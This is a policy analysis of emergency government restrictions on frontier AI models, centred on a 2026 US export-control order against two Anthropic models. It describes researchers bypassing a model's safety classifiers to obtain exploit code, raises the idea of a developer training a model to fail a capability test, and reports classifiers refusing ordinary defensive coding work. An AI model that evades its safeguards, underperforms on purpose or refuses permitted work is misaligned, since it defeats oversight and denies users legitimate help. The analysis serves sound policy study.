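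Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. In the 1998 dispute over supercomputers, GAO could identify the missing analysis because the government had published its thresholds and the study behind them. When an order is secret, outsiders can't notice that the ability the government fears is already free to download. Secrecy may often be unnecessary, as members of a National Research Council committee who had security clearances found for encryption.

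MacCarthy would replace sudden orders with testing before release. A neutral standards body would write tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control, and authorised auditors would apply them to every model, including Chinese open-weight ones. Hosting companies such as Hugging Face could not offer a foreign model until it had passed. This would make decisions predictable, but it wouldn't deal with dangers discovered after release, and customers could still download uncertified models from sites in other countries.

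The two sides disagree less if speed and secrecy have time limits. An order can take effect within hours and stay partly secret for two weeks, as long as a judge sees the evidence during that time and the public gets a short explanation at the end. Courts already review classified evidence in private, for example in surveillance cases.

### A sample rule

Applied to hacking, the seven provisions might produce a rule like this one, with invented time limits:

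1. The danger is that a foreign state's hackers use a model to break into networks faster than defenders can repair them.
2. The rule covers any model that completes the 32-step simulated attack in at least half its attempts with its safeguards switched off.
3. It excludes published weights, the developer's own vetted staff, and customers at home or in allied countries who repair widely used software.
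4. The Commerce Secretary signs each order. Any request that a company restrict a model voluntarily counts as an order.
5. The developer sees the evidence within two days, through a lawyer with clearance if necessary, and a judge rules within fourteen. The public then learns which model the order covers and why.
6. Government testers run the same attack on every stronger open-weight model, and the restriction ends when one of them passes.
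7. The order expires after four months unless the Secretary publishes new evidence for a renewal.

The fourth provision is there because officials arranged the satellite blackout without a formal order.

The rule depends heavily on one simulation. A developer could train its model to fail the test, though testers can make this more difficult by keeping the details of the network secret and changing them between runs. An official who wanted to keep a restriction in place could replace the test with a harder one. To prevent this, the order would have to fix the test's difficulty for as long as the order lasts, so that anyone who wants a stricter test has to write a new order and defend it before the judge.

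## A worked example: the US order of June 2026 on two Anthropic models

American officials had no rule of this kind in June 2026, when they decided that two new AI models were too dangerous for foreigners to use, so the Commerce Department sent the developer a letter. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time the United States had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. The order lasted 18 days. Officials published neither the letter nor the evidence behind it at the time, so some of the seven questions have only partial answers.

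### From release to recall

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to the public with strong safeguards against hacking, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing for defensive work.

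On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power, called administration officials about a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

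Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said officials called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which they didn't explain. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence "until further notice" before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world. This covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m.

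Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again that appropriate safeguards were in place for some users of Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the new terms, under which Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give the model to organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed restricted. A third letter, dated 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models, and public access returned on 1 July.

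Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a "supply chain risk" in March after the company refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In August a federal judge in California found that the label was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under another statute. Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it.

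### The two legal grounds

The law firm Mayer Brown's guide *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the June letter. The first is a section of the 2018 export-control act that lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before (Freifeld and Shepardson, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). The second is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

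Lawyers thought the letter stretched both. It treated the model itself as the controlled item, whereas the Biden administration's unenforced rule had covered only weights. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter named no such item. The letter also treated using a hosted model as receiving it, which contradicted BIS's opinions on cloud computing.

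Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds a comparison with ordinary software. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's source code can be a deemed export, but giving them the finished program in machine-readable form is not, even though a skilled engineer could work back from it to something like the source code. The department might argue that access to a model amounts to receiving it because of distillation, but the software rule suggests otherwise, since distillation is also a slow and imperfect way to recover what the developer kept back.

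The third stretch was geographical. The military-intelligence regulation applies to particular countries, but officials used it in the letter to require a licence for a Canadian. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but says a worldwide requirement on those grounds has no precedent.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, was more sympathetic. He thought the government had at least a plausible framework, unlike in the supply-chain case, because some of a model's answers could be controlled technology if they helped someone build or use a hacking tool. That theory would justify blocking those answers, but to justify blocking all access, officials would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't stop such answers.

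On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether he had gone through the public notice and interagency review that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). His answer described the usual practice for is-informed letters and doesn't settle whether the emerging-technology section has requirements of its own.

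Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. The order ended a week later, before any court had ruled on any of this. A judge may therefore never decide whether the department had the authority to issue it, and BIS could make the same argument in a future letter.

### Which danger officials had in mind

At least three accounts of the danger are public. Lutnick's letter cited the risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, without explaining what they might do with the models. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that Amazon's bypass had enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". A single-source report said that a group linked to China had got into Mythos and that officials feared it would copy the model. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export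 Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic says the government never raised this.

The remedy depends on which explanation of the problem is right. If someone had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic needed better classifiers. If spies had an account with a Glasswing partner, it needed to check its partners. If a Chinese laboratory was copying the model, it needed to look for accounts sending unusual numbers of questions. The letter did not specify which remedy would satisfy the government.

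Nobody seriously disputes that Mythos 5 could be dangerous. Anthropic itself says the model can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. The espionage campaign of 2025 also showed that a rival could use such a tool.

The argument is about Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so only its safeguards keep the public from Mythos 5's abilities. A bypass that disabled all those safeguards would in effect have released Mythos 5 to the world, while one that worked for a single kind of request would have released only answers of that kind. Anthropic calls the first kind of bypass a universal jailbreak and says no tester had found one for Fable 5. It had also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin, and says Amazon's method got past only blocks that were part of this margin.

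Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and largely agreed. She told Axios that the researchers had found flaws by asking what ordinary defenders would ask. She was a qualified outside reader, although Anthropic had given her the report. Kessler told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests models. According to Anthropic, CAISI has since tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agrees that they are extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers don't think Fable 5 was poorly protected on the day of the order.

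### Whether other models could do the same

Anthropic tried to reproduce Amazon's results with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and all eight models it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also described the abilities in Amazon's report as, by all accounts, unremarkable. Anthropic had a large financial interest in this result, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test. An American order on Fable 5 could not have stopped Chinese hackers from using Kimi K2.7.

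An administration official gave Axios a different reason for treating Anthropic's models separately, saying that no other model surpassed the bar Mythos had set. This is compatible with Anthropic's tests, because the official was talking about everything the underlying model could do, while Anthropic was talking about what Amazon had got out of it.

Hoefer, a government-relations strategist, describes this as a choice between two theories of control. Under the first, officials restrict a model only if it adds something that a rival can't get elsewhere. Under the second, a dangerous ability is enough to justify restricting a model, even if others already have that ability. He thinks critics dismiss the second theory too easily, because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, and a government that waits for proof may act too late.

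His point is weaker for a hosted model, which the developer can still withdraw later. Waiting still carries a risk, because customers keep the answers they have already received, including any they have used to train a copy. Many officials would accept that risk for a few days of checking, but they would reasonably refuse if they thought somebody was copying Mythos 5 at that moment. The single-source report about China therefore matters more to the case for acting quickly than Amazon's bypass does.

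### Two models and every foreigner

The order covered only two models but applied to every foreign national worldwide. It set no threshold. An official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the administration, but nobody has published a definition of that level, so developers can't check their models against it. Supercomputer makers had the same complaint in the 1980s. The four House members asked whether the department had evaluated all models against one standard, and what it would tell other developers.

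There is a reasonable defence of the worldwide scope. Anthropic was already blocking users in hostile countries, yet the Chinese group still used its product in 2025. Smuggled chips also reach China through third countries, and people could get around a control that covered only China in the same way. But a nationality test would still admit a Chinese agent with a stolen American identity, and it would block a British engineer repairing hospital software.

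Anthropic shut out Americans, which the letter did not require, because it could not sort its users by nationality. Perhaps it could have kept serving a few customers whose staff were known to be citizens, but Lutnick was threatening "prompt criminal and civil penalties", so it had little reason to try. The letter of 26 June handled the problem better because it approved whole organisations, including their foreign employees, and an AI company can check organisations against a list of accounts.

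Restricting access was faster and more complete than restricting chips or published code. The shutdown came about a day after Amazon's call and left no copies with customers, while the first loophole in the chip rules stayed open for a year.

### Narrower measures

Anthropic trained a new classifier to deal with the bypass, and it blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Officials could have ordered a repair of this kind on 12 June, with a deadline of a few days. They could also have suspended Fable 5 and left Mythos 5 available, since the Glasswing partners were not relying on the safeguards that Amazon had bypassed. Two weeks later, officials restored Mythos 5 before Fable 5.

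Officials say they tried a milder approach. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, "this would have never happened", and accused the company of a "lack of seriousness". Anthropic says nobody gave it details of the threat before the deadline. In its statement that evening, Anthropic said the government had supplied only verbal evidence, but also that the company had reviewed a report it took to be the basis of the order.

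So the company had seen something by Friday evening, but it's unclear whether it had seen it during the morning's talks. If it had, it knowingly refused to pause a product while officials looked into a specific finding. If it hadn't, officials asked it to withdraw its main new product without telling it why. The House members asked when the department had first raised its concerns, and whether the developer had received the evidence and a chance to respond.

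Mayer Brown suggests that in future the government could instead publish a technical description of the dangerous models and place it in the one-year 0Y521 category, so that every developer knows what worries the government. This would take longer than a letter, but officials could use a letter in the meantime.

### What eighteen days cost

The order cut off foreign customers from a service they had paid for, and it also shut out some of the people best placed to reduce the danger. Glasswing partners had no access to Mythos 5 for two weeks. Rozenshtein warned at the time that a control covering Anthropic's foreign employees could keep out researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

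The repair has a lasting drawback. Anthropic says the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Security professionals had already complained that Fable 5 refused ordinary defensive work, and CyberScoop expected the change to make this worse.

Customers also learned that their contracts didn't cover such an event. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, Spencer Fane, notes that 18 days is longer than the brief outages for which suppliers usually give credits but shorter than the failures that let a customer cancel. It recommends that buyers of AI services ask for a fallback model and for notice of any threatened government action.

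The order may also do less visible harm to the reporting of flaws. Amazon told the government about a bypass, and the government withdrew the product. Developers may now be slower to show their models to outside testers, and a rival company could see an advantage in reporting trivial findings directly to Washington. There is no evidence of either yet. Anthropic, by contrast, invited security researchers to submit bypasses and drafted, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, a scale for judging how serious a bypass is. The scale would rate how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon finding is right, that bypass would score low on at least the first two.

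### How the order ended

The order had no end date, and the department announced no test that Anthropic had to pass. The order ended because both sides wanted a deal. Anthropic was losing customers' trust, and Rozenshtein thought that a long ban on a leading model could weaken confidence in the whole American industry.

According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists Anthropic's commitments to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department can reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. The letter doesn't define either condition or provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal. Under the sample rule, which requires a judge to review the evidence within fourteen days, the ruling would have been due on 26 June, the day Commerce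 first eased the order. The review would probably not have delayed the settlement much, and it would have left a record of what the danger was.

Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under President George W. Bush, welcomed the lifting of the order but called the episode an example of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He pointed out that the same bureau was allowing sales of advanced chips to China. When a Republican member of the House committee asked whether Congress should examine BIS's policies instead of paying for more enforcement, Kessler answered that he didn't think more regulation meant more national security.

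### The case for the order

The order's defenders can say it was quick and got results. Sacks presented it as a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its product ahead of safety, and said he hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable 5 could go back on sale. That is roughly what happened. By July Anthropic had a tighter filter and had promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the testers, prompt reports of serious bypasses, and computing power for official research.

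Some of this would have happened anyway. Anthropic says the commitments combine new proposals with work already under way, including nearly two years of pre-release testing with the government. The filter is clearly a response to the order, but on the public evidence, the technique it blocks gave attackers little help.

The order probably affected other companies more. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had made government access before release voluntary and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take the voluntary route. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of approved customers, at the government's request. People who think officials should test every frontier model before release can fairly count this as a gain in safety. Companies also now face something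 close to a licensing system that Congress never passed, which is how a person familiar with the matter described it to Axios.

The earlier quarrel made some people suspect that a grudge was behind the order. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it and said it proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that officials hadn't explained why they had singled out one company. But the complaint came from one of Anthropic's own investors, and the department lifted the order within three weeks, though it could have left it in place. A government acting on a grudge would probably have been less accommodating. The motive remains uncertain, but the assessments of the order don't depend on it.

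### Verdicts on the order

The government's claim of danger was accurate for Mythos 5, with fairly high confidence, since its developer describes it as a formidable hacking tool and a rival state had already used a weaker one. The claim about Fable 5 was probably inaccurate. The government said the public could get at dangerous abilities through a failure of the safeguards, but the published tests suggest that users got only what other models already offered. Confidence in this second judgment is moderate, because most of the tests are Anthropic's. A classified finding that a Chinese group was copying the model would reverse it.

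The order was only slightly effective. Nobody outside Anthropic could use either model for most of the 18 days, so any spy with an account lost access. But open-weight models were four to seven months behind at hacking, so the order covered between a twelfth and a seventh of the time in which a restriction could have denied rivals anything. It didn't deny them any capability they could already get from Kimi K2.7. This judgment rests mostly on arithmetic, because it isn't known whether any rival was using the models when the order took effect.

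The order overreached, and this verdict deserves more confidence than the others. It covered allied governments, Anthropic's own engineers and defenders the company had already vetted, and it predictably cut off Americans as well. After two weeks, Lutnick himself exempted the engineers and many of the defenders. The only serious counterargument is that officials had one day, which was too little time to write a narrower order, but that would excuse only the first weekend and not the next two weeks.

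It is too early to say whether the order was self-defeating. The country was probably a little less safe during the 18 days, because defenders lost more than attackers did. Over a longer period, regular testing before release could easily make up for that. But the benefit of testing could be outweighed by a lasting loss of foreign customers or engineers, or by companies becoming less willing to report flaws the way Amazon did.
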